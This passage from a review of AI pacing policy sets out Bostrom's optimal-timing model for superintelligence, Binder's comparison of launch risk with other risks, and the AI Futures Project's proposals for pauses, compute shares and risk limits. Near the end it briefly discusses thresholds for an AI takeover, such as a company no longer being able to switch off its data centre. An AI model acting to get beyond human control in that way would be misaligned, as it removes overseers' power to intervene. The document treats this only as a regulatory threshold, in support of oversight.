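This model has no separate measure of safety. The regulator maximises society's expected payoff, and the maximin reasoning applies only to what the developer might know and want. A regulator would therefore set a higher cap for a technology with larger benefits, even if the chance of disaster were the same. The speed limit is still optimal in the paper when waiting gives time to fix a harmful technology. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only optimal rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

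### Timing for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy when

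(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

Waiting allows safety work to continue, but people die in the meantime. Let the risk at launch start at *p*₀ and decline at rate *r* a year, and let the yearly chance of death be *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best time to wait is

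*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20 percent | Launch now | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

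If progress is very slow, it is better to launch at once because waiting achieves little. When waiting is worthwhile, the formula implies that launching should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), regardless of the starting risk. This threshold is about 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and 3.4 percent if it halves each year.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Risk aversion about length of life leads to longer waits, and a better quality of life after launch leads to shorter ones. The most important change is to let safety work speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, ideally adjusting the launch date based on the results of safety tests.

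These short waits depend on whose survival counts as safety. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against other risks to humanity as a whole. Suppose those other risks total 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch ends them. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting about 29 years maximises humanity's chance of survival. For the people alive today, the same launch risk justified waiting about eight months. Binder also notes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should.

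Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which says that the original plan included an analysis based on minimising existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. But Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

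Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push development towards armed forces or less careful countries, or become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead to take it, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

### The pacing proposals

These models count different things as safety, so they also disagree about what a delay costs.

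| Source | What counts as safety | Cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | The chance that an existential catastrophe never happens | More time at each dangerous level |
| Gan | Monthly hazard below a ceiling, and low total risk during takeoff | Lost services and a smaller lead over rivals |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Society's expected payoff when the developer's knowledge and preferences are the worst possible | Delayed benefits |
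| Bostrom | Expected years of life for people alive now | Deaths before launch |

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. It describes four options:

- a temporary pause, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
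- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on each company's risk, which outside assessors would estimate

The first three restrict inputs, which the group calls imperfect proxies for risk. It prefers the fourth if governments can carry it out well. Under it, a company could meet the limit by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design instead of slowing down. But the group expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a government could more easily abuse a rule based on judgment than one based on computing power. It also doubts that a limit on near-term risk would reward long-term safety research, and the ceiling's poor result in Gan's simulation supports that doubt.

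The choice between minimum shares and a risk limit depends heavily on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. In Gan's baseline, minimum shares lower the risk by 58.6 points and a risk limit lowers it by 10.5. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, minimum shares lower the risk by 63.2 points and a risk limit by 65.0. The AI Futures Project expects late research to be much more productive, so its preference for a risk limit is reasonable on its own assumptions.

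Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in September 2026. As Gan summarises it, slowing capability gains could buy a year or two for alignment research and testing, and today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In Gan's scenario, extending the delay from one year to two lowers the minimum productivity at which any rule can keep both promises from 0.57 to about 0.41. But the rival might catch up after one year, and Gan notes that Amodei is optimistic about productivity but doesn't give a figure that a regulator could use.

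Assessors would also have to agree on what they are estimating. AI Futures Project says a takeover could count as irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only when more than a billion people are dead. The earlier threshold leaves time to act, but it is vaguer and harder to agree on. Under the later one, a company could report a low risk until governments had lost the power to intervene. The group suggests setting limits at several levels, from catastrophic risk to extinction. This would also let a regulator see whether a pause was making disasters less severe or only less likely.
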